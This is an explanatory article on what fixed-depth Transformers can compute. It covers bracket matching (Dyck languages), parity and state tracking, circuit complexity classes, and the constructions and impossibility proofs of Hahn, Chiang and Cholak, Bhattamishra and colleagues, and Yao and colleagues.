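# What Fixed-Depth Transformers Can and Cannot Compute: Bracket Matching, State Tracking and What Evaluations Can Conclude

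## What are bracket matching and state tracking, and how does a Transformer read a sequence?

Bracket matching and state tracking are two small tasks that researchers use to test the limits of the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. Bracket matching means checking or completing a string of nested brackets. State tracking means working out what state a system is in after a series of changes. A person does both by reading the symbols one at a time. A Transformer processes all the symbols of its input at once through a fixed number of stages, called layers, so it is not obvious that it can do either task on long inputs.

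### Two tasks to do by hand

The usual way to find which bracket must close the string `[ ( ) ( )` is to read from left to right and keep a list of the brackets that are still open. An opening bracket goes onto the end of the list. A closing bracket removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. A list like this, which grows and shrinks only at one end, is called a stack.

| Symbol read | Stack afterwards |
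|---|---|
| `[` | `[` |
| `(` | `[ (` |
| `)` | `[` |
| `(` | `[ (` |
| `)` | `[` |

One square bracket remains, so the answer is `]`. The last opening bracket in the string is round, so going by that alone would give the wrong answer.

An example of the other task, state tracking, is following a ball hidden under one of three upside-down cups in a row. The ball starts under the left cup. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, then the left and middle cups again. The ball moves to the middle, then to the right, and stays there during the third swap. One only has to remember the ball's current position. Liu and Lee (2026) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that people follow this game with little conscious effort. They also note that the game is even simpler with two cups, because every swap moves the ball to the other side, so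 it only matters whether the number of swaps is even or odd.

The two methods need different amounts of memory. Tracking the ball requires storing only one of three positions, however many swaps there are, whereas the stack grows with the number of unclosed brackets, which has no fixed limit.

### The bracket task and its three versions

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The language Dyck-k, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of correctly bracketed strings with k types of bracket. A string is in Dyck-k if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a string in Dyck-k, the closing bracket of the same type, and another string in Dyck-k. With one type of bracket, a counter of open brackets can replace the stack. With more types, the order of the open brackets also matters, which makes the task much harder, according to *Enhancing Reinforcement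 Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021). The string `( [ ) ]` has one opening and one closing bracket of each type but is not in Dyck-2, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open.

The number of brackets open after the first i symbols is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far. The nesting depth of a string is the largest value this number reaches, which is 2 for `[ ( ) ( ) ]`. Dyck-(k,D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose nesting depth is at most D. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced this bounded version in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* because human sentences nest much like brackets, but not very deeply. "The letter that the clerk that the manager hired lost has turned up" is already hard to follow, and clauses nested this way rarely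 go more than three deep. The bound also makes the memory needed finite. With two types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, and a reader needs only the current stack to process the rest of the string.

Papers on "the Dyck task" set different tasks. In recognition, the network classifies a whole string as valid or invalid, so it has to detect a mistake anywhere in the string. In generation, the network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Hewitt and colleagues say that a network generates a language if, for some threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly the strings in which every symbol's probability is above the threshold. After `[ ( ) ( )`, the closing square bracket and both opening brackets must be above the threshold, while the closing round bracket and the end of the string must not.

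The remaining version is predicting the next closing bracket. The evaluator supplies a correct beginning and checks only whether the network picks the right type. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) scored their trained networks this way in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, used a longer variant in which the model had to supply all the missing closing brackets of a string with three bracket types. Prediction is the most lenient of the three versions because guessing among k types is right one time in k, and the network doesn't have to detect errors or determine whether a bracket should close at that point.

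Such differences can make results look contradictory. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024), describes one group that found poor generalisation on bounded nesting beyond a depth of 1, and another, Yao and colleagues, that found strong generalisation. The two groups encoded positions differently and used different scoring methods. The first group required the full set of permitted next symbols at every point, while Yao and colleagues averaged over closing brackets.

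### Automata, parity and state tracking

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string in order. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. Some of the states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

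Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Dyck-(k,D) is also regular, since each permitted stack can serve as a state, with one extra state for strings that have already broken a rule. Dyck-k has no finite automaton, because a finite number of states cannot represent a stack of unlimited size.

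State tracking applies the same idea to a described world. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, define it as determining the state of the world after a sequence of updates given in the text. Each new state depends on the old state and the latest update, written sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Their examples include five people who trade coins, a few lines of Python that swap the entries of a list, and chess moves written only as a starting square and a target square. In each case, the last few updates alone are not enough to work out the final state.

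Theorists often state this algebraically, as a word problem. They treat each possible update as an element of a finite monoid, which is a finite set with a rule for combining any two elements into one, plus an element that changes nothing. The rule must be associative, so (ab)c and a(bc) give the same result. Solving the word problem means combining a whole sequence of elements into one. For a single light switch, the monoid has two elements, "leave" and "flip", and the word problem is Parity. For five cups, the elements are the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, which form a group called S5, the standard hard case. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) treats the word problem, recognizing a regular language and simulating a finite automaton as equivalent descriptions of state tracking. The algebraic form is useful because it shows that we can combine updates before we know the starting state. For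 example, two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, whichever cup hides the ball.

### What happens inside a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. A Transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words and here can be single brackets or swaps. The network represents token i by a vector xᵢ, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original base model). This vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself and one for its position. The position must be included because the next step is a weighted sum over tokens, and a sum is the same in any order. Vaswani and colleagues encoded positions with sines and cosines of many wavelengths. Yao and colleagues used the fraction i/n, where n is the length of the input.

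Each layer then performs two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Three matrices of learned weights, Q, K and V, turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at each position j to get a score:

sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

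αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The result for position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ. A layer's attention heads each do this calculation in parallel with their own matrices. The original base model had eight heads per layer.

A language model predicts the next token, so position i must not use any later tokens. Causal masking prevents this by setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every later position j, so softmax gives those positions a weight of exactly zero.

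The second step is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately and maps a vector x to W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant. After each of the two steps, the layer adds the step's output to its input. Practical models also rescale the vectors at this stage, which is called layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, leave it out of their formulas but warn that it can drastically change what the network can compute, depending on how it is modelled.

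After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token or, in a recognition task, a yes-or-no answer. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction.

### Why information only moves upward

Within a single forward pass, the vector at position i in layer 5 depends on the layer-4 vectors at positions 1 to i, which depend on layer-3 vectors, and so on down to the input. No layer receives information from the layers above it. If a fact about the sequence first becomes available in layer 5 at token 10, it can influence only layers 6 and above at token 11.

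A recurrent network, by contrast, keeps a state vector and updates it at each token. In the simplest form, the update is hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), where σ is a fixed function that maps each number into a limited range. The whole state after token 10 enters the first calculation for token 11, so the number of sequential calculations grows with the input. Vaswani and colleagues saw this as the drawback of recurrence, because it prevents the network from working on all positions of a training text at the same time. An attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations. The Transformer's fixed number of stages is therefore a limitation that came with a deliberate gain in speed.

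*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that a Transformer tracking state one token at a time eventually runs out of layers, because each new state has to sit at least one layer above the previous one. The paper illustrates the problem with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". In experiments it cites on Gemma2-9B, a fairly small language model, the upper layers settled on the river meaning while the lower layers still held a mixture of the river and financial meanings. When a later question mentions a cash machine, the lower layers at those tokens don't have access to the settled meaning, so the answer can be wrong.

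It would be tempting to conclude that a network with L layers can follow at most L updates. That does not follow, because one update at a time is not the only way to do it. With two cups, counting the swaps is enough and their order is irrelevant. With more cups, a layer could in principle merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next layer could merge the pairs into fours, and L layers would then cover 2ᴸ swaps. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge such shortcuts too. What needs settling is which tasks have a shortcut that fits into the same number of layers at every length. (A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back has another way out, since each written token re-enters at the bottom. A single forward pass excludes this.)

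### Idealised attention and limited precision

In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every unmasked position a nonzero weight, which makes proofs awkward. Many theorems therefore concern hard attention, which gives weight only to positions with the highest score. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 2 and 0. Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Unique hard attention gives all the weight to one of the tied positions, usually the leftmost, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Averaging hard attention splits the weight evenly between the tied positions, so the weights are ½, ½ and 0.

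Hard attention has some empirical basis. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, the first paper to prove limits of this kind, cites studies of trained Transformers whose attention often concentrates on one or a few positions. The choice between the two hard variants matters a good deal because an average over many positions can encode a count, for example as the share of 1s in a string, while unique hard attention has no comparable way to count.

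The other idealisation concerns precision, the number of bits in each internal number. Real hardware has fixed precision, say 16 bits, whatever the length of the input. This causes a problem in theory for long inputs, because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over n tokens gives each of them 1/n. If a number format has eight bits after the binary point, its smallest positive value is 1/256, so with a thousand tokens every weight rounds to zero and the average becomes zero. Theorists therefore often assume logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows as the logarithm of n. This assumption is mild, since twenty bits are enough to number about a million positions, and numbering twice as many takes one more bit.

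Mixed precision lies between the two, with precision fixed everywhere except inside the attention sum. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects results showing that this one relaxation already enlarges the set of state-tracking tasks that softmax attention can solve. It can even matter whether rounding happens after every addition or only at the end. Two theorems about "Transformers" may therefore concern different models of computation, so comparing them requires checking their assumptions first.

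### Three classes of circuit

Theorists compare Transformers with Boolean circuits to determine which shortcuts exist. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is unrelated to the nesting depth of brackets. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task on strings of every length n needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Circuit classes differ in how the circuits may grow with n. All three classes below allow polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n. Researchers usually also require that a simple program can construct the circuit for any given n. Without that condition, the circuits could have the answers to problems that no program can solve built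 into them.

AC0 circuits have constant depth and can use NOT gates, as well as AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. For example, an AC0 circuit can test whether a bit string contains two 1s in a row. Each neighbouring pair of bits feeds its own AND gate, and a single OR gate combines the outputs. The circuit has two levels regardless of the string's length.

TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, which no AC0 circuit family can compute. Adding constant inputs changes the threshold, so a gate can test, for example, whether at least two bits are 1. These threshold gates let TC0 compute Parity, which a theorem from the 1980s showed AC0 cannot do. Among three bits, the number of 1s is odd if at least one but not at least two are 1, or if all three are. The same method works for n bits with more gates but no more levels.

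NC1 restricts AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow as the logarithm of n. With eight swaps of cups, for example, four small blocks of gates merge the swaps in pairs, two more merge the results, and a last one produces the overall rearrangement. This takes three rounds, while 1,024 swaps take ten and a million take twenty. Each block has a fixed size because the cups have only finitely many arrangements, and grouping the swaps doesn't change the result because the combining rule is associative. The same method works for any finite automaton, so NC1 contains every regular language.

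Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Most researchers believe that NC1 is also strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it, and many of the limits on Transformers depend on that belief. A fixed-depth Transformer, one whose number of layers does not grow with the input, resembles a circuit of constant depth. With logarithmic precision, it can compute nothing outside TC0. The word problem of S5 is among the hardest problems in NC1.

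### Existence, training and unlimited length

Results of this kind concern expressivity, which is what a network can compute with some setting of its weights, rather than learnability, which is what training finds. A network cannot learn a task if no weights solve it, but the existence of such weights does not guarantee that training will find them. Strobl and colleagues report a hand-built Transformer that recognises Parity, and also experiments in which trained Transformers did not learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) observes a similar gap between expressivity and learnability in state-space models, a family of recurrent networks, on word problems where the order of the updates matters.

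The theorems also concern inputs of every length, although every real model has a maximum. If one fixes a maximum length, every language becomes finite and a large enough lookup table can handle it, so the distinctions between regular languages, Dyck-k and the rest disappear. Strobl and colleagues add that the maximum keeps rising in practice, and that the Parity failures occurred on strings that were not long. Some constructions behind positive results let the weights depend on the input length n, which in effect gives a different network for each length. This is a weaker result than one network that works for all lengths.

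Because these tasks allow inputs of any length, an impossibility result for fixed-depth Transformers means that each such network gives a wrong answer on some input, possibly a very long one. The result alone does not establish how long that input is. For a particular model with dozens of layers, it could be forty symbols long or longer than any input the model will ever receive.

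## Can a fixed number of layers match brackets nested without limit?

The answer depends on the kind of attention. Hahn proved that no fixed-depth Transformer with unique hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, recognises even Dyck-1, the language with one type of bracket. With softmax attention, networks of two to five layers can handle unlimited nesting, but their outputs are less confident or they need more numerical precision. Hahn's theorem does not cover these networks because its proof relies on hard attention.

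### Capturing a head's attention

The method comes from circuit theory, where Furst, Saxe and Sipser used it in 1984 to show that AC0 cannot compute Parity. One fixes some of the input symbols and shows that most of the others no longer matter. For example, suppose an attention head scores every 1 above every 0 and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position. If we fix the first bit to 1, the head attends only to that position, and the other n − 1 bits have no effect on it.

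A restriction is a rule that, for each input length n, fixes some symbols and leaves the rest free. Hahn's theorem applies to any hard-attention Transformer and any fraction C below 1, such as 0.99. For all sufficiently long inputs, some restriction leaves at least Cn symbols free, but the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. The theorem allows weights of any size, any precision, and feedforward networks that compute any function.

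### Removing the layers one by one

The proof works upwards from the bottom layer. Assume that each vector entering the lowest attention layer depends on at most c input bits. At the start c is 1, because each vector encodes one token and its position. The goal is to fix a small share of the input bits so that each vector leaving the layer depends on a larger but still constant number of bits. The layer can then be treated as part of the input encoding, so the network effectively has one layer fewer.

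Hahn first assigns arbitrary fixed values to the bits that influence too many vectors. Each of the n vectors depends on at most c bits, so there are at most cn links between bits and vectors, and only a small share of the bits can have many links.

A head's query at a given position is computed from a vector that depends on at most c input bits, so it has at most 2ᶜ possible values. For each value, the proof ranks all positions by the highest attention score they could reach. If the restriction forces a position near the top of this ranking to its highest score, the head never attends to any position ranked below it. The proof keeps enough of the ranking to include k positions that each have an input bit of their own. It counts a head as satisfied if, for every possible query, the restriction forces at least one of those k positions to its highest score. Some vectors appear near the top for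 very many heads, and fixing the few bits that such a vector depends on satisfies many heads at once.

To satisfy the remaining heads, the proof fixes each free bit with a small probability, setting it to 0 or 1 at random. The chance that a particular head stays unsatisfied falls exponentially with k. But k is constant while the number of heads across all positions grows with n, so on a long input some head will probably stay unsatisfied. The proof therefore uses the Lovász Local Lemma. If many bad events are each unlikely enough, and each depends on only a few of the others, there is a positive probability that none of them happens. The lemma applies because the earlier steps ensured that each head shares bits with a bounded number of other heads. Some restriction therefore satisfies every head and still leaves enough bits free.

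With H heads per layer, each vector now depends on at most c(2ᶜkH + 1) bits. Repeating the argument removes all the layers, as long as each round fixes a small enough share of the bits.

With one head and k = 10, this bound grows from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two, and the proof may need a larger k. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of the input length at which a real network must fail. Hahn notes that a Transformer may do well on short inputs.

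### From the theorem to Parity and Dyck-1

Once Cn is larger than c, at least one free bit has no effect on the network's output. In Parity, flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings. All the strings that fit the restriction pair up in this way, so the network is right on exactly half of them.

A badly placed fixed symbol could make the whole string invalid, as a closing bracket at the start does. Hahn therefore sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets before applying the theorem with C = 0.9. In an illustrative string of 100 symbols (the real argument needs much longer ones), 20 brackets are open when the middle 60 symbols begin. The theorem fixes at most 10 of those 60, which can reduce the number of open brackets to 10 at worst, so the 50 or more free symbols can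 always complete a valid string. If the network accepts that string, it will still accept it after a change to a free bracket that has no effect on the output, even though the numbers of opening and closing brackets are no longer equal.

The argument does not rule out some languages that look similar. The language 1\* contains the strings made only of 1s, and its automaton has two states, like the one for Parity. A hard-attention head can recognise it by looking for a 0. The language aⁿbⁿ contains strings of n a's followed by n b's. One head finds the end of the string, which gives the midpoint, and a later head looks for a b in the first half or an a in the second. In both languages a single misplaced symbol is enough to reject the string, so a restriction that fixes one can make all the other symbols irrelevant without causing a mistake. The argument rules out only languages in which fixing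 a small share of the symbols cannot decide the answer, whether or not they involve nesting.

The argument also fails for averaging hard attention. If all positions tie, the head averages over all of them, and no fixed symbol can stop it from attending to the others.

### Why confidence fades under softmax attention

Softmax attention gives every position some weight, but most positions in a long input can get only a little. If all scores lie between −A and A, the weight on any one of n positions is at most 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻²ᴬ), which is roughly e²ᴬ/n for large n.

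Suppose we change the symbol at position i. The vector at position i may change a lot, but every other position receives that change with a weight of order 1/n, so the other vectors change only by order 1/n. In the next layer, each of the other positions again receives the large change at i with a weight of order 1/n, plus an average of the small changes elsewhere. Each layer multiplies the change at these positions by some constant, but with a fixed number of layers it remains of order 1/n. Hahn concludes that changing any one symbol except the last alters the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a recurrent network that tracks Parity, by contrast, flipping one bit reverses the state at any input length.

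This result has more conditions than the one for hard attention. The weights and the number of layers must stay the same as n grows, the position vectors must stay bounded, and the functions inside the layers must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that their output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. The decline can start late. With scores between −5 and 5, a single token can still receive half of the attention in an input of about 22,000 tokens.

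This limits how low the network's cross-entropy can go. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Hahn considers bit strings that can end only after an even number of 1s. Two beginnings that differ in one bit need different predictions, but the network's outputs for them become nearly identical as the strings grow, and its cross-entropy approaches that of a model that predicts from symbol frequencies alone. For Dyck-2, cross-entropy stays above the best possible value by a constant amount, because the network ends up guessing whether a round or a square bracket should close.

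The network can still pick the right answer. If it assigns that answer a probability of 0.5001, its cross-entropy is poor, but it is counted as correct when only the more likely answer is scored.

### A network that computes Parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this gap to build a two-layer softmax Transformer, with two heads per layer, that computes Parity for strings of any length. The model computes its answer at a marker token in position 0. Let n be the length including the marker, and k the number of 1s. The encoding of position i contains the fraction i/n and a number that alternates between +1 and −1.

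1. The first layer attends to all positions equally, which gives every position the averages k/n and 1/n.
2. The feedforward network at position i computes [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n. This is 1/n if i = k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their results shows whether the marked position is odd or even, and therefore whether k is.

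For even n, the final score is (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2 tanh(c) / n², where c sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. The score is positive exactly when k is odd. For the string 101 with c = 1, n is 4 and k is 2, so the score is about −0.095. The network gives a probability of 0.476 that the number of 1s is odd, so it correctly answers "even". At n = 1,000, its probability for the correct answer is only about 0.5000004.

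Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of length 1 to 1,000, while the cross-entropy approached 1 bit per string, the value for random guessing. The construction is thus consistent with Hahn's lemma and still solves the task.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. If ε is zero, an added layer can rescale even the tiniest score to a standard size, keeping only its sign. Chiang and Cholak prove that this brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero for any such Transformer that already recognises its language. The rescaling violates Lipschitz continuity, so the lemma no longer applies. However, implementations use a positive ε, which makes the lemma apply again. In the experiments, layer normalisation with a positive ε improved the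 cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still got worse as the strings grew. Chiang and Cholak conclude that low cross-entropy is probably not a very useful measure of expressivity, because it can depend on such small details. That seems right, at least for judging whether a network can solve a task at all.

They also tested a trivial language, the bit strings that start with 1. The lemma applies here too, since one symbol decides the answer. Networks trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, which removes the fixed bound on them, solved the problem. So the fading influence of single symbols is not specific to counting or nesting. However, no training setting they tried produced a network that learned parity.

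One weakness of the construction is its position encoding i/n, which changes with the input length n. A language model with causal masking has no access to n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes the dependence on n by using three layers, but its network needs every position to attend to all the others. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer softmax network that works with causal masking, needs no layer normalisation and uses the same position encoding at every length.

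They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute Parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For Parity, this is n, the input length, because every flip changes the answer. For any function a one-layer Transformer computes, it grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Counting brackets with an average

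Averaging also solves Dyck-1, as Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal show in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). They represent an opening bracket by +1 and a closing bracket by −1. They set all keys to zero, so every score is the same and the head averages over the symbols read so far. At position i this gives Bᵢ/i, where Bᵢ is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to that point. A string is valid if Bᵢ never becomes negative and ends at zero.

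Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write this out as a two-layer network. After the first attention step, a feedforward network computes the error max(0, −Bᵢ/i), which is positive only where there are too many closing brackets. The second layer averages the errors. For the invalid string `())(` the values are:

| Position | Symbol | Bᵢ | Bᵢ/i | Error | Average error so far |
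|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `)` | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

The balance ends at zero, but the average error does not, so the string is invalid. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) formally verifies that both final numbers are zero exactly when the string is in Dyck-1. This result is consistent with the hard-attention theorem, because unique hard attention cannot take a uniform average.

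Here too, the margin shrinks as the string gets longer, and a single mistake near the end leaves an average error of only about 1/n². A network with the same weights at every length can compute the two numbers, but something outside the network has to test whether they are exactly zero. Precision also limits the length, but according to Bhattamishra and colleagues, the count works up to lengths that grow exponentially with the number of bits.

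They also trained small networks of at most four layers on 27 languages. For the languages in the table below, they used 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. At each step the network had to name every symbol that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every step was correct. Shuffle-2 has two bracket types, each balanced separately, so it includes `([)]`. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

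| Language | Network | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Transformer, causal masking only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | Transformer, causal masking only | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Shuffle-2 | Transformer, absolute position encodings | 100% | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Parity | Transformer, position encodings | 68.7% | 0% | not tested |
| Parity | LSTM | 100% | 100% | not tested |

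The trained networks seem to have learned the counting method. In a network trained on Shuffle-2, attention was almost uniform, and the attention step's output correlated at 0.99 with the ratio of open brackets to length. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, since a network could score well on short strings without counting.

Leaving out position encodings helped with counting but made Parity impossible. Without them, every position in a row of 1s has the same vector, and so does the average, so the network cannot distinguish an even number of 1s from an odd number. Limiting Dyck-1 to two levels of nesting caused a related difficulty, because the network had to detect when another opening bracket was forbidden. Even with position encodings, accuracy on this task was 74.6% at the training lengths and 3.1% at longer lengths.

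### Several types of bracket

Dyck-2 requires more than counting, because the network has to find the innermost unclosed bracket. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues describe a two-layer network that does this at any nesting depth. The first layer counts the unclosed brackets at each position. The second finds the most recent opening bracket with the same count as the current position. After `[ ( ) ( )` the count is 1. Both round opening brackets have a count of 2 and the square one has 1, so the network selects the square bracket and predicts `]`.

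Averaging gives the count divided by the position i, so the same nesting depth gives different values at different positions. Layer normalisation cancels the division and gives each depth its own direction. These directions get closer together as the input length n grows, so the network needs logarithmic precision. It also receives n as part of its position encoding. The head that selects the bracket uses hard attention, which softmax can imitate if its scores grow with n. Yao and colleagues explain that the network avoids Hahn's softmax bound because normalisation can magnify a small difference by a factor of order n.

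This network generates Dyck-k. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) also covers recognition. Its constructions use five layers to recognise Dyck-k and three to generate it. They have no position encoding, because a special token at the start of the string allows the network to compute positions. But the proofs assume unlimited precision and place layer normalisation inside the feedforward network, which is unusual. Hayakawa and Sato also trained networks on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 840. On the longer strings, accuracy dropped significantly for networks with position encodings but only slightly for those without.

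### Which claim is a theorem

"Transformers cannot match brackets" can therefore mean several things, and they are not all true.

| Claim about fixed-depth Transformers | Status |
|---|---|
| With unique hard attention, none recognises Parity, Dyck-1 or Dyck-k | Theorem, Hahn |
| With softmax attention, bounded weights and Lipschitz-continuous layers, cross-entropy on long strings approaches chance level for Parity and stays above the optimum for Dyck-2 | Theorem, Hahn |
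| With softmax attention, none computes Parity | False, Chiang and Cholak |
| With averaging hard or softmax attention, none can tell valid from invalid Dyck-1 strings | False, Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| With softmax attention, none handles Dyck-k at unlimited nesting depth | False if precision can grow with length and layer normalisation can magnify small differences, Yao and colleagues |

The broad version still circulates, partly because the abstract of Hahn's paper covers both kinds of attention in one sentence. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites Hahn's paper as showing that self-attention needs more layers or heads to handle hierarchical languages as inputs get longer. The 2026 paper then assumes that the number of layers needed rises in proportion to the nesting depth. Neither of Hahn's theorems implies this. The counting method does eventually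 fail at fixed precision, but with r bits it fails only at lengths exponential in r, and adding layers in proportion to the nesting depth is not the only way to reach those lengths.

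## How do Transformers match brackets when the nesting is bounded?

Yao and colleagues built two networks for Dyck-(k,D), the correctly bracketed strings with k bracket types and a nesting depth of at most D. One matches brackets from the inside out and needs D + 1 layers. The other counts open brackets and then finds the one to close, which takes two layers regardless of D. Both handle inputs of any length. Trained networks also do well on this task, though often by other methods.

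### What the cap changes

Hahn's impossibility proof for Dyck-1 begins by filling the first fifth of the string with opening brackets. If nesting depth is capped at D, no valid string longer than 5D symbols can start this way, so the proof no longer applies.

Capping the nesting depth also makes the language regular, because a finite automaton can have one state for each permitted stack. With eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, there are about 1.2 billion stacks. A network could hardly store a separate rule for each one, but writing down a single stack takes only about 30 bits, three for each of up to ten open brackets. An efficient network therefore has to use the structure of the stack instead of treating the states as unrelated.

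A small cap on nesting depth is realistic for human sentences, whose clauses rarely nest more than three deep. Stories and conversations can nest more deeply, but Yao and colleagues expect a fairly small limit there too. Most source code is also shallow because people have to read it, and programmers often move deeply nested parts into separate functions. Under the C standard, compilers should support 63 levels of parentheses in one expression, far more than anyone normally writes by hand.

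### Matching from the inside out

In the first construction, each token's vector holds a code for the bracket type, a bit for opening or closing, the position i/n, a bit for whether the bracket is matched yet, and an error bit.

The first D layers are identical. In each, one hard-attention head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left, and another finds the nearest one to the right. The left head gives position j the score j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if the token already has a partner and 0 otherwise. Later positions score higher, but subtracting 1 from a matched token's score puts it below that of any unmatched token.

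The feedforward network then compares each opening bracket with the token found on its right, and each closing bracket with the token found on its left. If the two form a pair of the same type, it marks them as matched. If one opens and the other closes but their types differ, it sets the error bit. If both open or both close, it changes nothing.

In `[ ( ) ( ) ]`, the first layer matches the two round pairs. It can't yet match the square brackets, because the nearest neighbour of `[` is `(` and the nearest neighbour of `]` is `)`. In the second layer, the heads skip the four matched symbols and match the square brackets. In `( [ ) ]`, the first layer compares `[` with `)` and records an error.

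A head in the last layer attends to any token with an error or without a partner, and the network accepts the string if there are no such tokens. A string nested D + 1 levels deep still has an unmatched pair after D layers, so the network rejects it.

This method needs more layers as the maximum nesting depth increases. It also uses a head that attends to later tokens, which causal masking prevents in an ordinary language model.

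### Counting first, then looking back

The second construction is the bounded version of the two-layer network already described for Dyck-k, and it attends only to the left. The first layer computes the average dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the number of brackets open at position i, and the second attends to the latest opening bracket with the same count.

After `[ ( ) ( )`, the count is 3 − 2 = 1, which identifies the first symbol, `[`, as the one to match, so the answer is `]`. The table gives the scores that select this symbol when D = 2 and the full string has length n = 6.

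| Position j | Symbol | Count dⱼ | Average dⱼ/j | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | 1 | 82.2 |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 1 | 73.9 |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 1/3 | 80.5 |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 1/2 | 74.2 |
| 5 | `)` | 1 | 1/5 | 80.8 |

As in the unbounded version, layer normalisation cancels the division by position. The network applies it to the pair dᵢ/i and (D + 2 − dᵢ)/i, which leaves a direction vᵢ with the angle arctan(dᵢ / (D + 2 − dᵢ)). With D = 2, a count of 1 gives 18.4 degrees and a count of 2 gives 45 degrees at any position. Because D is fixed, these directions do not get closer together as the input grows.

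The second layer's score for position j, as seen from position i, is:

20D² (vᵢ · vⱼ) + 2oⱼ + j/n

Here oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term is 20D² if the counts are equal and more than 2 lower if they differ. The second term favours opening brackets, and the third, which is never more than 1, favours the latest of them. A hard-attention head attends to the position with the highest score, which is position 1 in the example.

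The latest opening bracket at the current depth must still be open. If it had closed, the depth would have dropped, and only a later opening bracket could have brought it back to its current value.

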